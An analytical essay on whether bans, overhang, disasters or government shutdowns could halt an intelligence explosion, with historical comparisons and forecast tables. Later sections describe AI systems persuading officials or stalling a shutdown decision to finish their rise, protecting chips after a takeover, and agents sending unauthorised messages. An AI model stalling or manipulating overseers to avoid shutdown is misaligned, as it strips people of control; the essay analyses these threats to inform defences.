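*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), reluctantly reaches the same conclusion. It would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If methods improved threefold a year, inspectors would have to lower that limit to a single chip within about two and a half years to keep the same control. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and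 colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and spy on one another. Developers could still train medium-sized models, but only with approved methods, so a training run that used an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. Barnett points out that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that governments may not let inspectors into military laboratories.

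AI systems that do research make a ban on AI research much harder to enforce, because inspectors can't find these systems by interviewing people. They would have to monitor how people use existing models. Much AI research is programming, so inspectors would have to distinguish an agent improving a training method from one repairing a company's website.

Governments could not just order companies to delete the models, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it.

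How fast efficiency improves also affects what someone could do with a stolen or hidden model. In Tadepalli's simulations, software progress on a fixed stock of chips sustained itself in 85 per cent of cases where efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth.

### Compute overhang

The potential for progress may also build up during a halt. If chips get cheaper and researchers keep having ideas while large training runs are illegal, developers can use the cheaper chips and new ideas as soon as the ban ends. This accumulated potential is called a compute overhang. *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that progress after a pause would fall somewhere between resuming at its old rate and catching up with where it would have been without the pause.

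The size of the jump depends on what continues during the halt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. The table applies these rates to a five-year halt. Its figures assume that ordinary progress is a 15-fold gain a year (fivefold from compute and threefold from methods) and that developers use everything they have stored up as soon as the halt ends.

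| What continues during the halt | Gain stored up | Equivalent in ordinary progress | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper | 7.6-fold | 9 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Chips get cheaper and methods improve 1.5-fold a year | 58-fold | 18 months | 3 years 6 months |
| Chips, spending and methods all keep their usual pace | 180,000-fold | 4 years 6 months | 6 months |

The last row is unlikely, because companies would have less reason to buy chips if they could not train better models. They would still need some to run existing models, which MIRI's draft would allow. Some estimates of overhang are too high. A comment on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* suggests that the same budget would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause, based on a gaming card that was four times as good as its predecessor. But the cards came out two years apart, so the same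 rate of improvement would give only an eightfold gain in three years.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for other technologies that caught up suddenly after a pause and found no clear case. The comments mention land speed records as a partial example and the American navy between the world wars as a possible one. The lack of a clear case is some evidence against a large jump after a halt in AI, but AI may be unusual because its main input would keep improving for other customers during the halt.

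A halt could bring an intelligence explosion forward only if chips or methods improved faster during the halt than they would have without it. Overhang is a bigger worry for safety than for timing. In the table's second row, one new generation of models could include 18 months of ordinary progress, with no chance for researchers to study the steps in between. Governments could avoid this by raising the cap gradually. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* also argues that a faster rebound is a second-order effect, and that anyone who thinks it outweighs the time gained needs to show why. The time gained is worth more if researchers can use it to make existing models safer, and less if they can learn little from those models about later ones, as Amodei argued about a pause in 2023.

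### How long earlier restraints lasted

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments that moved genes between organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or caused cancer. Biologists apparently complied. The pause largely ended seven months later, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work go ahead.

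The American government paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS from October 2014 to December 2017. Such research can make viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions, and it ended when officials introduced a new review process. Governments can also reimpose a halt after lifting it, as the United States did when President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

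| Restraint | How long it held | Military value | Cost of the work | Visibility | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar pause | 7 months, then safety rules | Low at the time | Low | Low, but scientists published | A small community of biologists |
| Gain-of-function pause | 3 years | Some | Moderate | High for federal projects | Dozens of laboratories, many abroad |
| No human reproductive cloning | Since 1997 | None | Moderate | A genetic test could confirm a clone | Some fertility and animal-cloning specialists |
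| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975, with a large Soviet breach | High, in Soviet eyes | Moderate | Low | Most industrial countries |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970, with four newcomers | Very high | High | High for large nuclear plants | A few dozen countries |
| A halt to frontier AI | Not yet tried | High | High, but falling | High for data centres, low for software | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

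The ban on human cloning has lasted longest without a confirmed breach, although the United States has no federal law against it. Scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997 and cloned monkeys in 2018. A human clone would bring no military advantage and little profit, and attempts would probably cause many miscarriages. People who want superintelligence have much stronger reasons to break a ban.

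The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Despite its size, the breach lasted nearly twenty years, much longer than a secret AI project would probably need.

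The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries make in large plants that inspectors can visit, and many countries could rely on an ally's weapons instead of building their own. But the treaty never required the existing nuclear powers to stop improving their weapons. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs after it took effect, an average of one new country every 14 years, though South Africa later dismantled its own. A ban on nuclear weapons can still be useful after four countries have built them, but a single country could be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

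Frontier AI today resembles nuclear weapons because it needs expensive, visible facilities. As methods improve, it will become more like biological weapons, which a country can develop in ordinary-looking buildings. A successful ban on research would slow that change.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years. A worldwide cap on compute alone might add a few years. A halt could plausibly last decades, as the nuclear treaty has, if the cap were combined with inspections and an effective ban on research. These are guesses from a handful of cases. The halt would be less likely to last if machines could already do most AI research when it began.

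### Could anything make prevention permanent?

Scher and colleagues want the halt in MIRI's draft to last until researchers have a record of solving the safety problems, which they think might take decades. To prevent an intelligence explosion permanently, something would have to keep lowering the chance of a lapse for as long as people could build computers.

A world authority could provide this if it controlled chip production and outlasted every change of government. In a 2019 paper on dangerous technologies, Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He thought this surveillance might prevent a single person from causing a catastrophe, but warned that it could also help a despotic regime stay in power. Stopping superintelligence for ever could itself be a disaster on the view he took in 2013, when he classed permanent stagnation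 as an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that such a regime might last because a world government would have no foreign rivals. Past totalitarian states had rivals that tempted their citizens and exposed their failures. In 2008 he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

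Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers under their agreement, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a reasonable defence of a halt that ends when the danger does, but a weaker defence of a permanent halt, because any abuse of the monitoring could be permanent too.

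A taboo would need less surveillance. People who grew up with a ban might come to find building superintelligence as repugnant as cannibalism. But everyone who could do the work would have to observe the taboo. If a million people had the necessary skills and equipment and 99.99 per cent of them refused, a hundred would still be willing. Moral attitudes can also change completely within a few generations, as they did when most of the world came to condemn slavery.

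AI systems could enforce a ban for much longer than people could. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution's goals unchanged for millions of years or more. People die and their successors reinterpret the rules, but an AI system can store exact copies of its goals in many places and correct any copy that changes.

The enforcers would have to stay ahead of lawbreakers whose methods kept improving. If the ban applied to the enforcers too, they could do this only by controlling nearly all the world's chips. They would also need to be good enough at AI research to recognise it in every form, so their designers might have to build AI+ first. Such a ban could prevent AI++, but only after people had built machines that might be able to create AI++ and had kept them from doing so.

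## Could anything outside stop an intelligence explosion that had begun?

If AI+ systems have already started to build their successors and need only one year to reach AI++, an obstacle that takes three years to arrive can't stop them. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, but noted that some people would expect it to take days or less.

### Generation time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) concentrates on what he calls the generation time, which is the length of one cycle of the loop in which an AI system helps to build a better one.

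Many mathematical models of an intelligence explosion leave this time out. They say that capability, A, grows at the rate

dA/dt = kAʳ.

If r is greater than 1, growth has a vertical asymptote, so capability passes every finite level before a fixed date. If k = 1 per year, r = 2 and capability A starts at 1, A reaches 2 after six months and 100 after 361 days, then grows without limit as the year ends. Almost all the growth comes in the last few days, when hardly any obstacle could act in time.

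The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately sped up the work on the next. Ord points out that real improvements come in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute. If the nth loop of this process takes time Tₙ, capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the total time T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite and the total gain is infinite.

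A speed explosion, in which each loop takes half as long as the one before, meets the condition on time. Loops of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not meet it, because their total length grows without limit even though the loops shrink towards zero. If no loop can take less than a day, at most 365 fit into a year. Each loop adds a finite amount of capability, so the total is still finite at the end of the year, however large the gains.

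Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to EUV lithography may take decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An agent can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Training is another constraint. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a training run can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again.

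Ord expects progress to accelerate while machines take over from people and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth might become a fast but steady exponential, and later level off near some limit.

If each generation of AI needs some minimum time to produce the next, intelligence can't grow infinitely in a finite time, but reaching AI++ takes only a finite improvement. The time needed for a hundredfold improvement depends on how much each generation improves on the last as well as how long each generation takes.

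| Generation time | Seven doublings | 49 gains of 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | 21 months | 12 years |
| Starts at 3 months, falls 10 per cent each time | 16 months | 2.5 years |
| The same, but never below 4 weeks | 16 months | 4.6 years |
| Always 1 week | 7 weeks | 11 months |

The four-week minimum makes no difference if each generation is twice as good as the last, because the process finishes before reaching that minimum. Ord also warns that progress could be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and no faster, each year would still bring a decade of progress. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that AI improving AI probably won't start an intelligence explosion.

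### How much progress could fit into a year?

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 how much a software intelligence explosion might speed up progress. They ran many simulations, starting when AI can do all AI research and assuming that the supply of chips stays fixed. They varied three uncertain quantities. The initial speed-up in software progress from full automation ranged from 2 to 32 times. The number of times software quality doubled with each doubling of total research effort ranged from 0.4 to 3.6. The total gain in software efficiency possible before reaching its limits ranged from a million times to ten million billion times.

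Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60 per cent, and of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of new chips. Three years of progress separate GPT-4 from the models of early 2026, and ten years go back to before the transformer was invented. If AI++ is ten years of ordinary progress beyond full automation, these figures give about an 80 per cent chance that software alone would take more than a year to reach it or would never reach it. Davidson and Houlden stress that their ranges depend heavily on guesswork.

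Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation. They assume that returns to research stay at the levels estimated from past data and that no other bottleneck appears.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects 18 months at full speed between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The second milestone is close to AI+, so this estimate covers the approach to AI+, not the rise beyond it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same 18 months in a model where compute doubles every six months and, for a given amount of compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. If its formula is extended by another step of the same size, that step takes only about five weeks. The model was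 not built for this, and AI++ might be many such steps away, but the calculation shows how a rise lasting months could follow an approach lasting more than a year.

An intelligence explosion seems more likely to take one to several years than a month. To finish in a month, developers would have to avoid long training runs and slow experiments altogether, or find enormous gains in each generation of AI.

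### How fast could people respond?

A government that wanted to stop AI research would need to know where the important data centres are and have the authority to switch them off. The US Federal Aviation Administration had similar knowledge and authority over aircraft on 11 September 2001, when it ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. It already had the legal power, a list of the aircraft and a radio link to their pilots. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and nearly all were down within three hours.

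| Obstacle | Time to take effect | Could it stop a rise lasting a month? | A year? | A decade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to a known site | Hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government order under existing law | Days to months | Only with preparation | Probably | Yes |
| New national law | Usually months to years | Very unlikely | Possibly | Yes |
| New treaty with inspections | Years | No | Very unlikely | Probably |
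| Shortage that needs a new power station to end it | Immediate, and lasts years | Only if existing power is too little | Only if existing power is too little | It could delay the rise |

Operators can shut down their own sites quickly. A utility can also disconnect a site from the grid, but most data centres have batteries and diesel generators with fuel for a day or more, and some generate all their own power, so someone would have to turn those off too. Even a shutdown within hours might not contain a system that had already been copied elsewhere. Sending a terabyte of model files takes 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. But a stolen copy would still need a great many chips to continue research at the same speed.

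Governments have occasionally made treaties quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed the 1963 nuclear test ban in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, and it took effect within three months. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for years. If governments negotiated a treaty before an intelligence explosion began and gave inspectors the power to shut down data centres, the response could take hours instead of years. Chan and colleagues recommend this sort of preparation because progress would be too fast for normal policymaking. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise warns that there would be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

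The quickest responses are also the easiest to reverse. A power cut leaves the chips and files intact, so research can resume when the electricity comes back. To do more than delay the explosion, a government would have to use the interruption to put a more durable limit in place, such as a law or a treaty.

A war, pandemic or other independent disaster is unlikely to interrupt a short intelligence explosion. If the chance of such a disaster is 1 per cent a year, it is about 0.08 per cent over a month and about 10 per cent over a decade.

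### How much time would be left after someone noticed?

Officials can't respond to an intelligence explosion until they know about it. Suppose capability doubles seven times, the first doubling takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The whole rise lasts just under a year. If officials notice after the third doubling, when the system is eight times as capable as at the start, they have six weeks left. They would have three and a half days if the whole rise followed the same pattern but took a month, and 14 months if it took a decade.

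Outsiders might well notice an intelligence explosion late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that AI progress could accelerate inside laboratories before AI has had much effect on the economy. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their newest systems internally first, and that current reporting rules don't adequately cover this use. The Hugging Face incident is a discouraging precedent, because ten weeks passed between the agents' first unauthorised message and OpenAI's public admission.

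Better measurements would help, but Ord shows that they can't settle what will happen next. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 could be the start of a rise towards an asymptote, or of growth that keeps accelerating for ever without one. He suggests requiring developers to report their generation times. A government could decide in advance to act if the time between generations fell below, say, a month, without waiting for proof of an explosion.

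### Disasters that the process causes

Chalmers could not rule out a disaster caused by AI systems themselves. Such a disaster would stop an intelligence explosion only if it happened before AI++ and destroyed something the process needed. For example, Chalmers imagines a "singularity bomb", an AI+ whose main goal is to destroy the planet and which builds ever more intelligent successors until one of them can do it. That would end the explosion, but perhaps only after it had produced AI++.

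A nuclear war started by AI systems, or by a government afraid of a rival's AI, could destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories together. An engineered pandemic would leave the machines undamaged but could kill the people who run them. Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up the threat more than the defence, because a virus copies and spreads itself while people must manufacture and distribute vaccines.

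Data centres could keep working for a while without staff. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, something failed unexpectedly about once every three hours, but only three failures in 54 days needed much manual work. Chips and their memory failed at a rate equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year, so a large site could lose chips for years and still have most of them. But most power grids would probably collapse within days or weeks if nobody operated them or delivered fuel. If AI++ were only a few days away, the collapse might come too late to prevent it. If robots could run the grid and repair the machines, even human extinction would not stop the intelligence explosion.

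A takeover by AI systems would be a catastrophe for people, but it might not stop an intelligence explosion. Systems trying to keep improving would have good reason to protect chips and power stations, and people could no longer order a halt. Smaller disasters might be more likely to stop the explosion. An attack that shut down hospitals or banks for a week would leave data centres working, but it could persuade a government to cut off their power.

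### Could AI+ remove the obstacles?

AI+ systems might design better chips, persuade people to lift a ban or, as Chalmers expected, find new ways of exploiting energy. But new hardware takes time to make. A wafer of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory, so an intelligence explosion that lasted a month would end before any chip designed during it could be made. Denain and Rivière argue in *How fast could robot production scale up* that robots would also take time to manufacture, even if their abilities improved overnight.

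Estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could grow suggest how long these physical limits would last. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others, and finds that physical output would double roughly every year. Damon Binder reaches the same figure in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, even with heavy regulation. If AI's power capacity grew at that rate, 30 GW would become about 32 GW after a month, 60 GW after a year and 30,000 GW after a decade, which is nine times the world's present average electricity use. These figures assume that machines already run the economy, and building the first generation of robots and factories would take more time.

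AI+ could therefore do little about a shortage of power or chips within a month, though it could do a great deal over a decade. But an intelligence explosion that finished in a month would have to run almost entirely on existing hardware, so the obstacle most likely to stop it is people deciding to switch off that hardware.

Persuasion is the fastest way for AI+ to remove that obstacle, because it needs no factories. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given basic personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two typed conversations, and both times he persuaded the other person to let the AI out, though that person had meant to keep it confined. He never published the conversations, so they are weak evidence,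 and persuading one person is much easier than persuading several governments.

During a short rise, however, AI+ might only have to delay a decision, without changing anyone's mind. If shutting down a data centre requires officials to agree, a system that kept them arguing for a month could complete the rise before they decided. A government could avoid this by making developers renew their permission to operate every few days and cutting the power if officials did not agree to renew it.

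## How likely is it that at least one of these obstacles intervenes?

At least one obstacle is more likely to intervene than any particular one, because AI developers who escape a war may still face a ban, a financial crash or a chip shortage. If a delay of a few weeks counts, obstacles have already intervened, since OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026. The chance that an obstacle will delay developers by years is much harder to estimate.

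In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the organisation now called MIRI published an early list of obstacles, without giving probabilities for them. Their paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", named four "speed bumps" on the way to human-level AI: chips might stop improving, researchers might run out of easy discoveries, a disaster might make society collapse, or people might be disinclined to build AI. Like Chalmers, they counted active prevention as disinclination. They also listed things that could speed up progress, such as more data and the rewards of being first. They concluded that nobody should be 90 per cent confident either that AI would arrive within a century or that it would not.

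### A calculation with ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders assign a probability to every step toward transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). They wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which defined transformative AGI as roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

The first five steps are technical. Researchers have to find the right algorithms (60 per cent) and a way for AI systems to learn faster than people (40 per cent). AI has to do work equivalent to a person's for less than $25 an hour (16 per cent). Companies have to build cheap, capable robots in large numbers (60 per cent) and massively expand the production of chips and power (46 per cent). The product of these probabilities is about 1.1 per cent.

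The other five steps are derailments that the world has to avoid.

| Derailment | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% | 10% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 10% | 5% |
| War | 30% | 10% |
| Pandemic | 10% | 5% |
| Severe depression | 5% | 2% |
| At least one of these | 62% | 28% |

The last row comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding each derailment. For 2043, the product is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.38. Multiplying it by 1.1 per cent gives the final estimate of 0.4 per cent.

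Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a lower risk of derailment for 2100 than for 2043, even though the later date leaves 57 more years for something to go wrong, because they expect most derailments only to delay the work. A war in 2035 that set research back by fifteen years would make developers miss the 2043 deadline but not the 2100 one.

They also advise anyone who expects AGI within five to ten years to use lower odds of derailment. If the risk is constant, a 62 per cent chance between 2023 and 2043 is equivalent to about 22 per cent over five years. That is far higher than the 0.5 to 1.5 per cent that surveys imply for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Most of the 22 per cent comes from regulation and war, which could derail AI while killing few people or none.

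### How the technical forecasts look in December 2026

The deadline is still more than sixteen years away, but some of the technical forecasts already look too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the step to $25 an hour was the least likely. According to OpenAI's August figures, the median researcher used just over $600 of AI a day, and agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. That works out to about $194 for an eight-hour day, or $24 an hour. The comparison is crude because the agents did only tasks they were suited to, whereas transformative AGI would have to do nearly everything at that price.

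The length of the tasks AI can complete has also grown faster than many specialists expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts for a METR benchmark of the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. In April the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

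The forecast for chips and power also looks low given the pace of construction, but replacing most human labour would take far more chips than companies have committed to buy. Robots have made less progress, although driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

An intelligence explosion would need much less than transformative AGI. A developer could automate its own research without any robots, and could afford to run an AI researcher that costs far more than $25 an hour. Without the steps for cost, robots and mass production, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers give 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.38, or about 9 per cent by 2043. Their headline figure is therefore a poor guide to the chance of an intelligence explosion, even for someone who accepts every number in it.

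### What can go wrong when forecasters multiply

Multiplying many probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did this, and that their 46 per cent estimate for chips and power would otherwise have been much lower. But it is hard to imagine a world in which five difficult things have already gone right, and forecasters who fail to do so will give the later steps probabilities that are too low.

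Multiplying the probabilities may also count the same difficulty twice. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* noticed that its 60 per cent for algorithms already drew on evidence of how complicated projects fail, and asked why it should then be multiplied by further factors for things that might go wrong.

The risk of war has a similar problem. If developers have expanded chip production massively by 2043, war has probably not destroyed Taiwan's factories permanently, so the remaining risk from war should be less than 30 per cent. The 62 per cent makes more sense if the technical steps are read as what would have happened without a derailment, but then the risk cannot include dangers that arise only once AGI exists, such as a pandemic that somebody uses AGI to create.

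Multiplying the probabilities also magnifies any caution in the individual estimates. Suppose five independent obstacles each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The chance of at least one is then 23 per cent. If a cautious forecaster rounds each estimate up to 10 per cent, the combined chance rises to 41 per cent.

### How the obstacles are linked

The 23 per cent chance that at least one of those five obstacles occurs assumes that they are independent. If they always occur together, the chance is 5 per cent, and if no two can occur together, it is 25 per cent. Links between obstacles matter more when the individual risks are larger. With Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures for 2043, the chance of at least one derailment could be anywhere from 30 to 85 per cent, depending on how the risks are linked.

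Some of these obstacles would clearly occur together. A war over Taiwan would cut off chips, frighten the investors who pay for data centres and destroy the trust that a joint halt depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that such a war and a collapse in AI funding each have a 5 per cent chance, and that a war would cause a collapse 60 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one is then 7 per cent, compared with almost 10 per cent if they were independent, but the chance of both is 3 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent. The link makes a delay of any length less likely but a long delay more likely, because companies short of money would take longer to replace the lost factories.

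That example holds the overall chance of each obstacle fixed, but accounting for a link that forecasters have overlooked can raise that chance. For example, an accident makes a halt more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance that it will happen by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16 to 18 per cent by that year. If one in six such accidents led to a halt, accidents would add nearly three percentage points to the chance of a halt by then.

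A halt by one side could also raise the chance of war. A country that had stopped its own developers would have more to fear from a rival that carried on, and might bomb the rival's data centres. A joint halt with inspections could lower the chance of war, because each government would have less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough by the other.

War can make some obstacles less likely. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 53 per cent of respondents expected a conflict between the United States and China to concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. One suggested reason is that both governments would invest more in AI and guard their advances more closely. So although a war could destroy chip factories, it could also make funding easier to get and a voluntary halt very unlikely.

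A long delay caused by any one obstacle gives the others more time to occur. A ten-year chip shortage, for example, would leave ten more years in which a war or a ban could stop the work.

### Forecasts that allow for a slowdown

Some forecasters estimate how quickly AI could improve and then adjust for outside events. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* (Schwarz, 2025) describes how the forecasting company FutureSearch did this to predict when AI will code much better and faster than the best human engineers. Its model gave a median of January 2032. After considering government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and mistakes or other priorities at the leading companies, its forecasters moved the median to November 2033. Schwarz calls this a delay of about a year, though the dates are 22 months apart.

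In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), Schwarz moved his forecast from 2032 to 2031. He still thought friction with governments was real but doubted it would slow development much. The brief withdrawal of Anthropic's models that June fits his view.

A median date is a poor guide to the chance of a very long delay. Suppose an obstacle permanently blocks AI in 10 per cent of possible futures and has no effect in the rest. The median moves to the date by which the original forecast gave a 56 per cent chance of success, which may be only a few months later than the original median.

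The AI Futures Project leaves such obstacles out of its forecasts. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they all now assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", because its forecasters think this is more informative than guessing at various levels of slowdown. One forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that by January 2030 a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A separate 10 per cent chance that a government stops the work first would lower that to 54 per cent.

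Regulation may delay the use of AI more than its development. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls regulation a very strong reason to think that AGI could take more than three years to spread through the economy. But a developer can use AI to build better AI before hospitals and banks adopt it.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of timelines, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The other 20 per cent covers technical failure and disagreement about definitions as well as every war, shortage and ban. On this forecast, the chance that outside obstacles hold off AGI until 2100 is therefore at most about 20 per cent.

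### The published probabilities

The table collects the published estimates. The figures for war, depression and regulation by 2043 and 2100 come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Those for a catastrophe caused by AI come from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts gave the lower figures for slow AI progress and the higher ones for rapid progress. The last column uses Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe over a hundred years. The delays are rough judgements. A dash means nobody appears to have published a probability for an obstacle on the necessary scale.

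| Obstacle | Next few years | Longer periods | Likely delay | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity | 0.5 to 1% from 2022 to 2030 | 4 to 8% by 2100 | A decade to many centuries | 0.1% |
| Pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | — | 1.8% by 2100 | Years to centuries | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI that kills a tenth of humanity | 0.08 to 1% by 2030 | 2 to 10% by 2100 | Years to centuries | — |
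| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.03% in 5 years | 0.6% in 100 years | Several years | 0.01% |
| Extreme solar storm | Under 2% to 12% in 10 years | — | Months to a few years in the worst-hit regions | — |
| War that cuts off chips | — | 30% by 2043 and 10% by 2100, for any derailing war | 2 to 10 years | — |
| Collapse in funding | — | 5% by 2043 and 2% by 2100, for a severe depression | Under 2 years to a decade | — |
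| Electricity shortage | — | — | About 1 extra year for every 2 years of work | — |
| Halt by one developer | Happened in 2026 | — | None to 19 months | — |
| Halt by one country | — | 30% by 2043 and 10% by 2100, for any derailing regulation | 7 to 38 months | — |
| Treaty between the United States and China | 5% before 2030 | — | A few years to decades | — |

Some of the estimates conflict. Ord's 3 per cent for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic is higher than the superforecasters' 1.8 per cent for a pandemic that kills only a tenth of humanity, though the smaller catastrophe ought to be more likely. Ord also counts as existential catastrophes some futures in which people survive under permanent oppression, where AI research might continue. His 10 per cent for AI is not in the last column because that figure includes takeovers by AI systems that could go on improving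 themselves.

Surveys are a poor way to estimate the probability of a war over Taiwan. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) asked nearly 450 experts about the next ten years, and they pointed to fighting over Taiwan, among other developments. But the share of experts who expect a war can be much higher than the probability they give it. If every expert thought a war was 51 per cent likely, all of them would say they expected one.

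Estimates of how likely governments are to act depend heavily on how severe the action has to be. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Twenty-nine forecasters on the website Metaculus were asked, in effect, whether the United States and China would sign an agreement limiting AGI before 2030, and they put the chance at 5 per cent. The gap makes sense because a restriction on releases need not stop research.

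Most of the missing estimates in the table are for shortages and halts, so the available figures cannot be combined into a total. The closest published figure for permanent prevention by governments is Bryan Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of a lasting totalitarian world government. Caplan did not estimate whether such a government would ban AI, and it might prefer to build AI itself.
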